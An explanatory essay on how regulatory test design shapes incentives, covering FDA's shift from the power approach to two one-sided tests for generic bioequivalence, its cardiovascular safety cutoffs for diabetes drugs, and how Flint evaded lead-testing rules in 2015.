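FDA statistician Donald Schuirmann compared the two rules in *A Comparison of the Two One-Sided Tests Procedure and the Power Approach* (1987). His example used a limit of 20 units and 10 degrees of freedom, which means 12 volunteers in a simple crossover study. The table shows the largest measured difference that passes under each rule.

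| Standard error | Power approach | Two one-sided tests |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.2 | 18.2 |
| 2 | 4.5 | 16.4 |
| 4 | 8.9 | 12.8 |
| 6 | 13.4 | 9.1 |
| 8 | nothing passes | 5.5 |
| 10 | nothing passes | 1.9 |
| 12 | nothing passes | nothing passes |

Under the power approach, a measured difference of 10 units passes in a study with a standard error of 6 but fails in one with a standard error of 2. Yet the more precise study gives much better evidence that the products are within 20 units of each other. Its 90% interval runs from about 6 to 14, whereas the less precise study's runs from about −1 to 21. The two one-sided tests therefore pass the more precise study and fail the other.

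This happens because the first step tests whether the products are identical, while the maker only has to show that they are similar. As in EPA's older wastewater analysis, a product can fail over a trivial difference if the study is very precise. In this example, the power requirement excludes studies with a standard error above 6.44. Below that ceiling, the largest measured difference that still passes shrinks toward zero as precision increases.

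Schuirmann also calculated how often each rule would clear a generic that differed from the original by exactly 20 units. Under the two one-sided tests, the rate never exceeds 5%. Under the power approach, it depends on the study's precision. The worst case is 6.05% with 10 degrees of freedom, 9.58% with 40 and 11.88% with 100, and it approaches 20% as the number of volunteers grows. In studies of realistic size, the worst case is therefore between the 5% that some users assumed because they ran the significance test at that level and the 20% that others assumed because they required 80% power.

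The 20% comes from the power requirement, since a study with exactly 80% power misses a 20-unit difference one time in five. The figures are lower for smaller studies because their estimates of power vary a lot by chance. Many studies near the ceiling fail the requirement for that reason alone, which keeps out some bad generics.

### The size an applicant would choose

A simplified case, in which the standard error is known exactly, shows what the power approach encouraged makers to do. The "minimum" here is the smallest study with 80% power. The table gives a generic's chance of passing when its true average differs from the original's by 0, 10 or 20 units.

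| Study size | Power approach: 0 apart | 10 apart | 20 apart | 90% interval: 0 apart | 10 apart | 20 apart |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum | 95% | 71% | 20% | 75% | 40% | 5% |
| Twice the minimum | 95% | 49% | 2.3% | 98% | 63% | 5% |
| Four times the minimum | 95% | 20% | 0.01% | over 99.9% | 88% | 5% |

Under the power approach, no maker gains from a study larger than the minimum. A generic 10 units from the original is well within the limit, but quadrupling the study cuts its chance of passing from 71% to 20%. A perfect copy fails 5% of the time whatever the study's size. In the model by Hossain and colleagues, only companies with bad products always ran the smallest test allowed. Here, companies with good but imperfect copies have the same reason to do so. They also have little reason to improve their laboratory methods once they meet the requirement, because more precise measurements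 lower the standard error, as extra volunteers do.

In practice, a maker's best choice was a study slightly larger than the minimum, because if a study is designed for exactly 80% power, the power calculated from its own data falls below 80% about half the time. That size was close to the one at which a bad generic was most likely to be approved.

### Where the power approach did better

In the first row of the table, the power approach clears both the acceptable generics and the bad one more often. The assumption of a known standard error exaggerates its advantage on acceptable generics, because it removes the risk of failing the power requirement by chance. But Schuirmann still found some advantage with 40 degrees of freedom, at the level of precision where the power approach made the most errors. There, the power approach cleared more of the acceptable generics near the edges of the allowed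 range, while the two one-sided tests cleared more of those in roughly the middle third.

Schuirmann replied that the advantage came from accepting a wrongful clearance rate of about 9.6% instead of 5%. A regulator willing to accept 9.6% could run the two one-sided tests at the 9.5% level, which would then match or beat the power approach across the whole allowed range. In the simplified case, running the tests at the 20% level reproduces the first row exactly and improves on the power approach for acceptable generics in every larger study.

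The power approach was much safer in large studies, where it almost never cleared a generic at the limit. But this offers little protection when the applicant chooses the study's size, because the maker of a bad generic won't run a large study. The power approach also rejected generics that were within the limit. With 40 degrees of freedom and a standard error of 2.5 units, it almost never passed a generic 12 units from the original, which would pass about 93% of the time under the two one-sided tests.

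Small studies often fail the replacement test even when the generic is a perfect copy. With a standard error of 10 units, a perfect copy passes slightly less than 25% of the time. The statisticians Hauck and Anderson had proposed a test that passes more generics in such studies. Their p-value is the difference between the p-values of the two one-sided tests, and it has to be below 0.05. Schuirmann points out that a study with p-values of 0.44 and 0.40 would then pass with 0.04, although it had not come close to ruling out either that the generic was too weak or that it was too strong. He thought an inadequate study should have no chance of passing, and the two one-sided tests guarantee this once the standard error is large enough.

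### What the power requirement achieved

The power requirement was an improvement on the significance test alone. In the simplified case, if nobody checked power, a generic at the limit would pass 71% of the time in a study a quarter of the minimum size, and the rate would approach 95% in still smaller studies. The requirement capped this rate at 20%. Above the minimum size, however, a more precise study was still more likely to fail a generic that differed even slightly from the original, because the regulator was still testing for any difference.

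The same power requirement would have been mostly redundant with an interval cutoff. It would have excluded some imprecise studies that can pass the two one-sided tests, such as those with standard errors between 6.44 and about 11 in Schuirmann's example. But it would not have given anyone a reason to avoid precision, and the wrongful clearance rate would have stayed at or below 5%. The power minimum was therefore a problem only because it was combined with the wrong cutoff.

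FDA's version had its own flaw because the analyst estimated power after the study. A maker could plan a reasonable study and still fail the requirement because the volunteers' results happened to vary more than expected. Requiring a set number of volunteers, or a power calculation submitted in advance, avoids this problem.

### How FDA changed its rule

The better rule was available for years before FDA recommended it. Li and colleagues trace it to work by Westlake and Schuirmann in 1981. An earlier proposal for tricyclic antidepressants, which Schütz dates to 1978, was the "75/75 rule". It required at least 75% of volunteers to absorb more than 75% as much from the generic as from the original. Drugs with erratic absorption would have had difficulty passing. If absorption varies by 35% from dose to dose in the same person, only about 73% of volunteers would meet the threshold even if the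 original were compared with itself.

FDA recommended the two one-sided tests in July 1992, about two decades after the workshop and five years after Schuirmann's paper. Its Division of Bioequivalence explained, in guidance reprinted in *General Guidances*, that standard methods based on the null hypothesis are "not appropriate to assess bioequivalence". According to BEBAC, Schütz's consultancy, no other country's regulator had ever adopted the power approach.

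The 1992 guidance also set the scale for the comparison. FDA's *Statistical Approaches to Establishing Bioequivalence* (2022), a draft revision, describes the rule that the 90% confidence interval for the ratio of the two products' averages should usually fall between 80% and 125%. These limits are symmetric as ratios, because if the generic delivers 80% as much as the original, the original delivers 125% as much as the generic. Analysts work on a logarithmic scale, where the limits are −0.223 and +0.223. The choice of 80% and 125% is a clinical judgement about which products should stay off the market, not a statistical result.

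The whole interval has to fit inside the range, so a generic that measures 20% below the original fails. If absorption varies by 25% within a person and 28 volunteers complete the study, the measured ratio must be between about 90% and 112%.

FDA issued final versions of two bioequivalence guidances on 28 May 2026 (Eglovitch, *FDA finalizes two guidances for industry on establishing bioequivalence*, 2026). FDA's *Statistical Approaches to Establishing Bioequivalence; Guidance for Industry; Availability* (2026) lists clarifications on sample size and outlying data among the changes. The standard range is still 80% to 125%, and makers must meet it to two decimal places, so an interval that starts at 79.99% fails.

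### The design rules that remain

FDA still makes many recommendations about study design. In its current guidance, it says at least 12 volunteers should provide usable data, or 24 for highly variable drugs. In the 2022 draft, it also recommends at least 80% power, but this is now the power to demonstrate equivalence, and the maker calculates it when planning the study.

Makers usually need well over 12 volunteers to meet the interval cutoff anyway. With 12 volunteers and 25% variability, the measured ratio would have to be between about 96% and 104%, and a perfect copy would pass only about one time in three. The 12-volunteer minimum matters more for drugs with very steady absorption. At 10% variability, a perfect copy would pass about 87% of the time with six volunteers.

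FDA's recent experience fits the change in incentives. *Common Bioequivalence Study Design Deficiencies and How to Avoid Them* (Zhang, 2026), a talk to the generic drug industry, lists inadequate sample size among the most common causes of failed studies. Under a bare significance test, having too few volunteers would have helped the companies that ran those studies.

Some habits from the power approach have survived. BEBAC complains that regulatory assessors still sometimes ask for power calculated after the study, or suspect a company that ran a very large study of forcing its result. The World Health Organization advises that there is no need to calculate power after the study. BEBAC gives the example of a study planned for 80% power that had more scatter than expected, a measured ratio of 92% and two dropouts. Its interval ran from 80.36% to 105.32%, so the product passed, although the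 study's estimated power was only 51%. The chance of passing a product whose true ratio was at the limit was still just under 5%. A very large study doesn't raise that chance above 5% either. Such studies let through generics with small real differences, but those differences are within the range that FDA has chosen to accept.

Other design rules address tests that are not sensitive enough to differences between products. FDA generally recommends single doses because they tend to reveal those differences better than repeated doses do. For the same reason, it relies on a study in fasting volunteers for many ordinary tablets. Food can affect some formulations differently, so makers of slow-release products should also test after a meal, generally a high-fat one of 900 to 1,000 calories.

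Generic drug makers must submit every bioequivalence study they have run on the same formulation, including pilot studies and failures. This is a legal requirement, whereas most of the guidance is only advice. Without it, a company could repeat a study until one passed and submit only that one. A company that slightly changes its formulation after a failure may still not have to report the failed study, because the rule covers only studies of the same formulation.

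Zhang describes applicants who tried other ways to rescue a failed study. Some enrolled more volunteers after seeing the result, and others added variables to the statistical model until the product passed. FDA accepted neither approach. A maker that is unsure how many volunteers it needs can plan an interim analysis in advance, using a method that keeps the overall error rate at 5%.

Companies can't drop a volunteer's data just because the result is unusual. An unusual result may come from a defective tablet, or from a minority of patients in whom the two products behave differently. To exclude the data, companies need a record, made at the time, that the study plan was breached, such as a clinician's note that the volunteer didn't swallow the tablet. Testing the same person again doesn't justify removing the first result. Companies must also keep samples of both products for five years.

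FDA classes a drug as highly variable if its measurements vary by 30% or more within the same person. Showing that a good copy of such a drug fits the ordinary range can take a very large study, so FDA lets makers use limits that widen with the variability of the original. Some other regulators accept a version of this. In BEBAC's example of that version, the limits are about 72% to 139% at 45% variability. The maker measures the original's variability in its own study, so noisy data can once again make it easier to pass. To guard against this, FDA wants volunteers to take the original more than once, so that the analyst can measure its variability directly, and it allows wider limits only for the measurements that prove highly variable. In the 2022 draft, FDA also tells applicants to make sure that extreme values haven't inflated the figure.

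## Diabetes drugs: from a risk cutoff to minimum exposure

FDA replaced a design minimum with an interval cutoff for generic drugs, but proposed the reverse for diabetes drugs. In 2008 it set an interval cutoff for the risk of heart attacks and strokes from diabetes drugs, and in 2020 it proposed replacing that cutoff with minimum numbers of patients and years of treatment.

People with type 2 diabetes have too much sugar in their blood because their bodies respond poorly to insulin. A company wins approval for a new diabetes drug mainly by passing a benefit test, which shows that the drug lowers blood sugar. But a drug that lowers blood sugar could still harm the heart, and cardiovascular disease is the leading cause of death among these patients. A hazard test is meant to rule out such harm, but before 2008 the test was weak. *More Than 7 Years of Hindsight* (Regier, Venkat and Close, 2016)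 describes trials that typically lasted six months and often excluded anyone with heart disease.

### The rosiglitazone dispute and the 2008 limits

In 2007 the cardiologist Steven Nissen and a co-author pooled 42 trials of rosiglitazone, a widely used diabetes drug sold as Avandia, and reported 43% more heart attacks among patients who took it. The estimate was imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from a 3% to a 98% increase. It still led to a congressional investigation, and critics accused FDA of failing to protect the public.

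There had been other warnings, and FDA (2018) listed several in a briefing for its advisers. One involved muraglitazar, an experimental drug. Of 2,374 patients who took it, 35 died or had a heart attack or stroke, compared with nine of 1,351 in the control groups. The risk ratio was 2.23, but with so few events the confidence interval was wide, from 1.07 to 4.66.

In July 2008, FDA's committee of outside experts voted 14 to 2 that every new glucose-lowering drug should have a long-term cardiovascular trial or equivalent evidence. FDA issued its guidance that December. It later re-examined the main rosiglitazone trial and became much less concerned about heart attacks, so the concern that led to the rule was probably mistaken. By 2015, FDA had lifted its special restrictions on the drug.

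The guidance applied to the risk ratio, which is the rate of major cardiovascular events on the new drug divided by the rate in the control group. These events are usually cardiovascular deaths, non-fatal heart attacks and non-fatal strokes. What a company had to do depended on the upper end of the ratio's 95% interval:

- At 1.8 or above, the company needed more data before it applied for approval.
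- Between 1.3 and 1.8, FDA could approve the drug, but the company generally had to run another trial afterwards to bring the upper end below 1.3.
- Below 1.3, the company generally needed no further trial.

FDA also wanted the measured risk ratio itself to be reassuring, and said that 1.5 would not be, even if the upper end of its confidence interval were below 1.8. A trial that measured a ratio of 1.5 would need about 460 events to bring the upper end down to 1.8. The lower end would then be about 1.25, and because that is above 1, the same data would meet the cutoff and show that the drug raises the risk.

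### From a risk limit to a trial size

FDA named no sample size, but the limits imply one. Analysts work with the logarithm of the risk ratio. If the two groups are equally large, its standard error is about 2/√d, where d is the number of patients in both groups together who have an event. A drug with measured ratio R meets a limit L when

ln R + 1.96 × 2/√d < ln L.

If the drug has no effect on the heart, ln R will be zero on average, but chance will push it up or down. To pass 90% of the time, the company must leave room for 1.28 standard errors of bad luck on top of the 1.96. This gives

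d = 4 × (1.96 + 1.28)² / (ln L)², or about 42 / (ln L)².

A limit of 1.8 requires 122 events, and a limit of 1.3 requires 611. Companies planned their trials around these requirements. Novo Nordisk, for example, designed SUSTAIN-6, its pre-approval trial of semaglutide, to continue until at least 122 events had occurred. Hirshberg and Katz cite an estimate of 600 to 700 events for the 1.3 limit in *Cardiovascular Outcome Studies With Novel Antidiabetes Agents*. Both worked for AstraZeneca, which was running such a trial.

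The table adds a limit of 1.5, which many of FDA's advisers later favoured as a single pre-approval test.

| Limit on the upper end | Events for 90% power | Highest measured ratio that passes | Chance that a drug raising risk by 30% passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 | 122 | 1.26 | 44% |
| 1.5 | 256 | 1.17 | 21% |
| 1.3 | 611 | 1.11 | 2.5% |

The first limit was therefore a loose check that let promising drugs reach patients sooner, and the second provided most of the protection. But even the first limit required more data than companies had been collecting. Saxagliptin, liraglutide and alogliptin, three drugs that FDA reviewed around 2008, had 40, 38 and 18 cardiovascular events, respectively, in their original applications. With 40 events split between equal groups, the confidence interval around a measured ratio of exactly 1 extends up to about 1.9. With 18 events, it extends to about 2.5.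 The later outcome trials of the same drugs recorded 1,222, 1,302 and 621 events.

The formula depends on the number of events rather than the number of patients, so a company can finish sooner by recruiting people who are likely to have heart attacks. SAVOR-TIMI, the saxagliptin trial, enrolled 16,492 patients, nearly 80% of them with established cardiovascular disease, and followed them for a median of 2.1 years. They had about 3.5 events per 100 patient-years (a patient-year is one patient followed for one year). At that rate, a trial needs about 17,000 patient-years to reach 611 events. With healthier patients who have one event per 100 patient-years, it would need about 61,000.

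The cutoff therefore influenced who entered the trials as well as how large they were. FDA had encouraged companies to include high-risk patients, and the companies had their own reason to go further. The drawback is that more than 70% of adults with diabetes don't have cardiovascular disease, as Robert Ratner of Georgetown University pointed out in Healio's *FDA committee debates merit of CV outcomes trials for diabetes drugs* (2018).

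### What the trials found and cost

FDA had suggested that companies could meet the limits by pooling their ordinary trials, but Regier and colleagues report that every novel diabetes drug approved after 2008 was tested in a dedicated outcomes trial, typically with 5,000 to 15,000 people. By October 2018, Ratner had counted 26 cardiovascular outcomes trials with over 190,000 patients. FDA reviewed eight completed trials that companies had run to satisfy the guidance, and none showed excess cardiovascular risk.

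Several trials showed a benefit instead. Empagliflozin reduced major cardiovascular events by 14% and cardiovascular deaths by 38% in the EMPA-REG OUTCOME trial, and liraglutide reduced major events by 13% in LEADER. *Report from the 4th Cardiovascular Outcome Trial (CVOT) Summit* lists unexpected benefits in four more trials, including SUSTAIN-6, which Novo Nordisk had planned only to exclude a ratio of 1.8. FDA later approved empagliflozin and liraglutide for reducing cardiovascular risk (Mezher, 2020, *FDA Revamps Safety Testing for new Type 2 Diabetes Drugs*).

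The trials also revealed possible harms that the cutoff did not cover. More patients on saxagliptin than on placebo were hospitalized for heart failure, but the drug still met the 1.3 limit because heart failure was not among the events that counted. The increase was similar in size for alogliptin, a drug in the same class, but not statistically significant, and a larger trial of a third drug in the class found no increase. In the canagliflozin trials, more patients on the drug had amputations.

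Jennifer Green of Duke University told FDA's advisers that a large outcomes trial could cost more than $500 million. Regier and colleagues suggest that the expense drove companies away from diabetes, and note that Bristol-Myers Squibb left the field. AJMC's *After FDA Panel Vote, Some See Next Generation of Cardiovascular Safety Trials* (2018), however, describes an American Diabetes Association paper that rejected the idea that the trials discouraged drug development but accepted that they added to drug prices.

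None of the eight trials found excess risk. This may mean that new diabetes drugs rarely harm the heart, so the trials were a waste of money as safety tests. It may also mean that the cutoff worked as a deterrent and companies dropped risky drugs early. The trial results don't show which explanation is right, because they include only the drugs that companies chose to keep developing.

FDA's advisers were also split, voting 10 to 9 in October 2018 that companies should still have to exclude an unacceptable cardiovascular risk for every new diabetes drug, even without a warning sign. According to FDA's *Summary Minutes of the Endocrinologic and Metabolic Drugs Advisory Committee Meeting* (2019), all members wanted changes. They asked for a simpler rule, a broader range of patients, and attention to outcomes such as heart failure and kidney disease.

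### The 2020 draft

FDA withdrew the 2008 guidance in March 2020 and published a four-page draft, *Type 2 Diabetes Mellitus* (2020), that sets no general limit on the risk ratio. The draft mostly sets minimum requirements for the design of late-stage (Phase III) trials. The last column of the table applies the rule of three, the surgeons' 3/n shortcut.

| Who must take the new drug | Minimum | Highest plausible rate of a harm that nobody suffers |
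|---|---|---|
| All patients together | 4,000 patient-years | 0.75 per 1,000 patient-years |
| Patients treated for at least one year | 1,500 | 1 in 500 |
| Patients treated for at least two years | 500 | 1 in 167 |
| Patients with stage 3 or 4 chronic kidney disease | 500 | 1 in 167 |
| Patients with established cardiovascular disease | 600 | 1 in 200 |
| Patients older than 65 | 600 | 1 in 200 |
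| Patients in at least one of the last three groups | 1,200 | 1 in 400 |

The last four rows are coverage rules, which govern who is in the test regardless of its result. They address the complaint that the outcome trials had concentrated on one kind of patient. Without the 1,200 minimum, a company could fill all three quotas with the same 600 people, because an elderly patient with heart disease and kidney disease counts towards each.

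FDA gave three main reasons for the change. None of the outcome trials had found an increased risk of ischaemic events, which are caused by blocked blood flow. The trials had also shown that companies could recruit patients with serious complications and learn from them. And the advisers had wanted further trials after approval to depend on whether the drug's own data showed signs of risk. In its press release, FDA (2020) said it wanted to look beyond ischaemic disease and include people who might be more vulnerable to side effects.

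FDA can still use a version of the old approach. If a particular drug raises a safety concern, the agency may ask the company to collect a minimum number of relevant events to exclude "a meaningful degree of risk". It expects to agree on this with the company before the Phase III trials begin.

Drug companies complained that the recommended database was too prescriptive, unnecessarily large and poorly justified, according to a summary in the trade publication Pink Sheet's *Type 2 Diabetes Drugs Can Skip Cardiovascular Outcome Trials*. Some clinicians had already objected to relaxing the rule at all. Nissen told AJMC in 2018 that loosening standards was not good public policy, and Green said there was no substitute for large randomised outcomes trials.

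In May 2026, FDA's website still listed the proposal as a draft and "not for implementation", more than six years after the agency withdrew the rule the proposal was meant to replace.

### What each rule can detect

Suppose a company gives its drug for 4,000 patient-years, has a control group of the same size, and sees one major cardiovascular event per 100 patient-years in each group, or 80 events in total. The measured ratio of the two event rates is 1, and the upper end of its 95% confidence interval is about 1.55, above the old limit of 1.3. In a trial this size, a drug that raises the risk by 30% would look significantly worse than the control only about 22% of the time, compared with about 90% in a trial with 611 events.

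Enrolling sicker patients would improve these figures. At SAVOR-TIMI's event rate, the same exposure would yield about 280 events, and the upper end of the interval would be about 1.26. But the draft doesn't specify an event rate or the size of the control group, and a smaller control group widens the interval.

In return, the minimum covers many kinds of harm. Every patient who takes the drug for a year provides information about the liver, kidneys, bones and anything else that might go wrong, including problems nobody anticipated when planning the trial. The quotas add patients in whom some harms are more likely to appear. But the minimum doesn't guarantee enough events of any one harm to put a tight limit on its risk. The rule of three also works best for harms that hardly ever happen without the drug, such as a rare form of liver failure. Heart attacks are common in people with diabetes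 anyway, so researchers have to compare rates with and without the drug, which takes far more data than noticing that a harm has occurred.

The outcome trials were so large, however, that they also gave more information about rare harms than the new minimum would. SAVOR-TIMI gave saxagliptin to about 8,200 patients for roughly 17,000 patient-years. If none of them suffered a particular harm, its rate would be at most about 0.17 per 1,000 patient-years, less than a quarter of the 0.75 under the draft. The 2020 approach requires much less exposure, so its breadth comes from its quotas and from not focusing on a single named harm.

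A company can also choose how to meet the minimum exposure. In the notice announcing the draft, FDA asked whether the number of patients or the number of patient-years matters more. Treating more patients helps detect rare harms that appear quickly, while longer treatment helps detect harms that develop slowly. The one-year and two-year minimums guarantee only 2,000 patient-years (1,000 patients for one year and 500 for two). The company could supply the other 2,000 patient-years by treating 4,000 more people for six months, which would provide little evidence about harms that take years to develop. The quotas for older and sicker patients have no minimum duration.

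Companies still run cardiovascular outcomes trials without the cutoff. Pink Sheet's *US FDA Panel Will Reckon With Need For Diabetes Drug CV Risk* (2018) reported that FDA's advisers expected this, because a proven heart benefit helps a drug compete. epocrates' *ACHIEVE‑4* (2026) describes a recent trial that compared orforglipron, a new pill, with insulin in 2,749 patients at elevated cardiovascular risk. The pill met its safety target. But competition gives a company a reason to run such a trial when it expects a good result. The 2008 rule also applied to companies that suspected their drug harmed the heart, and those companies have the least reason to run a trial voluntarily.

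### Results that drift towards "no difference"

The interval cutoff also had a weakness that more events could not cure. Some patients in the drug group stop taking the drug, and some in the control group start taking a similar one, which Hirshberg and Katz call "drop in". Both make the groups more alike. If a drug multiplies the risk by R while patients take it, the drug group spends a share a of its time off the drug, and the control group spends a share b of its time on a similar one, the trial will on average measure

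[1 + (1 − a)(R − 1)] / [1 + b(R − 1)].

A drug that raises the risk by 30%, exactly the 2008 limit, has a 2.5% chance of passing a trial with 611 events if everyone follows instructions. If the drug group is off the drug for 30% of the time, the expected ratio falls from 1.30 to 1.21 and the chance of passing rises to 14%. If the control group also spends 20% of its time on a similar drug, the expected ratio falls to 1.14 and the chance rises to 36%. The confidence interval stays the same width on the logarithmic scale, because its width depends on the number of events and the trial continues until it has 611. Extending this last trial to 1,500 events would raise the chance of wrongly clearing the drug to about 71%, because the interval would narrow around 1.14 instead of 1.30.

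Hirshberg and Katz give the example of FIELD, a trial that tested the benefit of fenofibrate, a drug that changes blood fats. About a tenth of each group stopped taking their assigned pills, and 17% of the placebo group started other lipid drugs, compared with 8% of the fenofibrate group. The trial missed its main goal, and they think these changes may have contributed. The changes made a benefit harder to detect, but in a hazard test they would have made it easier for the drug to pass.

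The diabetes trials were open to this problem because doctors could not ethically leave the control group's blood sugar untreated. They could add other glucose-lowering drugs to the placebo, so the control group was not on a true placebo, as FDA notes. Regier and colleagues say patients on placebo were likely to receive more of these drugs than patients on the study drug. The SAVOR-TIMI protocol addressed drop-in directly with a design rule that barred both groups from taking other drugs in saxagliptin's class or a related one.

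Drug regulators' general answer is to require evidence of assay sensitivity. The international guideline ICH E10 defines this as a trial's ability to tell an effective treatment from a less effective or ineffective one (quoted by EFSPI, a European federation of pharmaceutical statisticians, 2024). A trial demonstrates this ability by finding a difference. If it finds none, the company must support the trial's assay sensitivity in other ways. FDA's edition of the guideline covers two of these: historical evidence that similar trials reliably detected the effects of such drugs, and proper conduct of the new trial.

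A non-inferiority trial also assumes, without testing it, that the older drug worked as expected, as FDA explains in a passage quoted in RAPS's *When Can Non-Inferiority Trials Establish Efficacy*. Practical Neurology's *Tirzepatide Approved by FDA to Reduce Cardiovascular Risk in Adults with Diabetes* (2026) reports that in August 2026 FDA approved the cardiovascular claim based on a trial in which tirzepatide was no worse than dulaglutide, another diabetes drug, but not shown to be better. The trial supports a claim of reduced risk only if dulaglutide itself reduced risk in those patients, which the trial could not confirm because it had no placebo group.

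The requirement to show that a trial was sensitive is harder to meet in safety trials. FDA's *Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials* (2016) covers trials of whether a drug works, where a placebo group can show whether the trial could detect an effect. In a cardiovascular safety trial, the placebo is already the comparison, so the equivalent check would be a third group taking a drug known to cause heart attacks. No ethics committee would allow that, though a positive control in a test of an AI model raises no such problem.

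There is some indirect evidence of what the trials could detect. Those that found fewer deaths on empagliflozin, or more heart failure on saxagliptin, could evidently detect some differences. *Statistical power for MACE and individual secondary endpoints in cardiovascular outcomes trials* (Birker, Meier and Nauck, 2022) estimates that the larger trials had at least an 82% chance of detecting a 15% difference in major cardiovascular events, though two smaller ones had only 69% and 51%. These calculations address only random error, and a trial with plenty of events can still suffer from poor adherence.

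FDA has also acted on the two remaining issues, the choice of comparison and the conduct of the trial. Boehringer Ingelheim compared its drug linagliptin with an older one, glimepiride. Hirshberg and Katz report that FDA objected because nobody knew how glimepiride affected the heart. If glimepiride were harmful, linagliptin could be equally harmful and still produce a ratio of 1, so FDA also required a trial against placebo. In a trial of the blood thinner rivaroxaban, over a quarter of patients stopped treatment early and about 8% withdrew their consent. The results suggested that the drug reduced cardiovascular risk, but FDA's advisers were worried about the missing data and recommended against approving that use. FDA then asked the company for more data.

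## Lead in drinking water: how both kinds of rule were evaded in Flint

The US rule on lead in tap water set minimum requirements for test design and a cutoff for the results, and in 2015 the city of Flint, Michigan, evaded both. The city reported a passing result a few months before a local paediatrician showed that the share of its children with raised blood lead had nearly doubled.

Water usually leaves a treatment plant almost free of lead and picks it up from pipes and solder on the way to the tap. Flint had bought its water from Detroit, which added a chemical that coats the pipes. In April 2014, state-appointed emergency managers switched the city to the Flint River to save money, and the city's own plant did not add the chemical. In its *Final Report* (Davis, Kolb and colleagues, 2016), a task force appointed by the governor put most of the blame on the Michigan Department of Environmental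 Quality (MDEQ), which was supposed to enforce the federal rule.

### The rule in 2015

Under the Lead and Copper Rule of 1991, a water system collects samples from its customers' taps and reports the results to the state. It is therefore the applicant, and it hopes to find little lead. The rule had four parts:

- Number: at least 100 homes every six months for systems serving more than 100,000 people, and 60 for those serving 10,001 to 100,000.
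- Coverage: only high-risk homes, half of them with lead service lines (the pipes that connect a house to the water main) and half with lead solder or lead plumbing indoors. The system had to return to the same homes each round unless it lost access or a home no longer qualified.
- Procedure: a sample from a cold tap after the water had stood in the pipes for at least six hours.
- Cutoff: no more than 10% of samples above 15 parts per billion (ppb). The Code of Federal Regulations (1996) treats this as the same thing as a 90th percentile of at most 15 ppb.

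A water system that exceeded the cutoff had to warn the public and start replacing lead service lines. This was a point cutoff because it did not account for the uncertainty in a sample of 60 or 100 homes.

### From 71 readings to 69

In the second half of 2014, Flint reported 100 samples with a 90th percentile of 6 ppb. The next round ran from January to June 2015. On 25 June, an MDEQ official emailed the city that its 90th percentile, based on 39 results, was over the cutoff of 15 ppb. He hoped the city would have 61 more samples by the end of the month and that they would be below the cutoff. The ACLU of Michigan, a civil liberties group, obtained the email through a public records request.

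The city collected 71 samples. MDEQ accepted 60 as the minimum because recent estimates put Flint's population just below 100,000. That was defensible under the rule, although the email suggests MDEQ was still expecting 100 samples five days before the deadline. The lower minimum made the test weaker. If 15% of a city's high-risk homes have water with more than 15 ppb of lead, the city has about a 10% chance of passing with 100 randomly chosen homes and about an 18% chance with 60.

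MDEQ also told the city to remove two readings, of 104 and 20 ppb. *Quantiles and the Flint water crisis* (2017), a post on the blog of the statistical software company SAS, lists all 71 readings. Eight were above the cutoff: 18, 20, 21, 22, 29, 43, 43 and 104 ppb. The 90th percentile is the reading whose rank, counting up from the lowest, is 0.9 times the number of readings. The table rounds fractional ranks up.

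| Readings counted | Above 15 ppb | Share | Rank that counts | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 71 | 8 | 11.3% | 64th | 18 ppb |
| 70, without either the 104 or the 20 | 7 | 10.0% | 63rd | 13 ppb |
| 69, without both | 6 | 8.7% | 63rd | 13 ppb |

The 63rd reading was 13 ppb and the 64th was 18 ppb, so moving down one rank was enough to cross the cutoff. MDEQ's official figure was 11 ppb, the 62nd reading, apparently because it rounded 0.9 × 69 = 62.1 down to 62.

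Excluding one sample would have been enough to keep Flint from exceeding the action level for lead. Michigan Public's *How dropping two of Flint's lead test numbers changed things* (2015) reported that it would not, because a textbook formula that averages the 63rd and 64th of 70 readings gives 15.5 ppb. But under the regulation, the action level is exceeded only if more than 10% of samples are above 15 ppb, and seven out of 70 is exactly 10%. *Flint Water Crisis*, a page of code that accompanied a letter to the magazine *Significance*, uses counterexamples to show that eight of nine common percentile formulas can give a different answer from the proportion of samples above the limit.

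Only the number of readings above 15 ppb matters, so removing the 104 had the same effect as removing the 18 would have had. The city could also have passed by adding low readings, but this near the cutoff it would have needed nine more, making eight high readings out of 80, to match the effect of excluding one high reading.

Excluding the two readings would not have helped Flint pass a rule based on a confidence interval. SAS calculated that, without them, the 95% confidence interval for the 90th percentile was 8 to 43 ppb. If the rule had required 95% confidence that no more than 10% of homes were above 15 ppb, a city testing 69 or 71 homes could have had at most two high readings, and Flint had six after the exclusions. But with 60 homes, such a rule would allow only one high reading, so a city where just 3% of homes were above 15 ppb would fail more than half the time.

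### The grounds for the exclusions

MDEQ excluded the 104 ppb reading on the grounds that it came from LeeAnne Walters's home, which had a water filter, and the 20 ppb reading on the grounds that it came from a business. The rule did call for sampling homes, and the Code of Federal Regulations' *Monitoring requirements for lead and copper in tap water* (2007) bars sampling from taps with treatment devices. But that restriction exists because filters make readings too low, so it gave little reason to exclude a reading as high as 104 ppb. Walters also told the ACLU that the filter had been disabled before the test, on the city's instructions.

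In Michigan Public's *Expert says Michigan officials changed a Flint lead report* (2015), MDEQ's director denied that the department had dropped the results on purpose and said the laboratory drops any test that doesn't meet the protocol. Elin Betanzo, a former EPA water official, argued that a high reading should count even if the site should not have been sampled. Nobody disputes that MDEQ had the readings removed, but there is still disagreement about why.

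The better objection is that MDEQ enforced the eligibility criteria selectively. Barry Nussbaum, a former chief statistician at EPA, told Langkjær-Bain in *The murky tale of Flint's deceptive water data* that some of the low readings might also have come from businesses, homes with filters, or homes without lead pipes. Even a reasonable exclusion criterion can bias the result if officials apply it only to readings they dislike.

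The two exclusions mainly spared Flint the public warning and the pipe replacements, but the city still did not qualify to go without corrosion treatment. A large system could do so only if its lead levels were at or below 5 ppb in two consecutive rounds of testing, and Flint's were 6 and 11 ppb. MDEQ ordered treatment in August 2015. EPA held that the treatment should never have stopped. In Michigan Public's *State admits Flint did not follow federal rules* (2015), MDEQ's director conceded that his staff had used the wrong federal protocol.

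### The wrong homes

The choice of homes probably distorted the results more than the exclusions did. Marc Edwards, the Virginia Tech engineer who led the independent testing, called it the main reason the city missed the worst of the lead. The city certified that every home it tested had a lead service line, but officials later admitted that they didn't know which homes had them. The EPA Office of Inspector General's *Management Weaknesses Delayed Response to Flint Water Crisis* (2018) confirms that Flint had not kept the records it needed to identify those homes.

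In a March 2016 court brief, community and environmental groups suing the city and state said that only six of the 324 sites Flint had used for lead testing since 1992 had confirmed lead service lines by November 2015. They also said that the utilities administrator had asked city employees to bring in samples from their own homes or find volunteers on Twitter.

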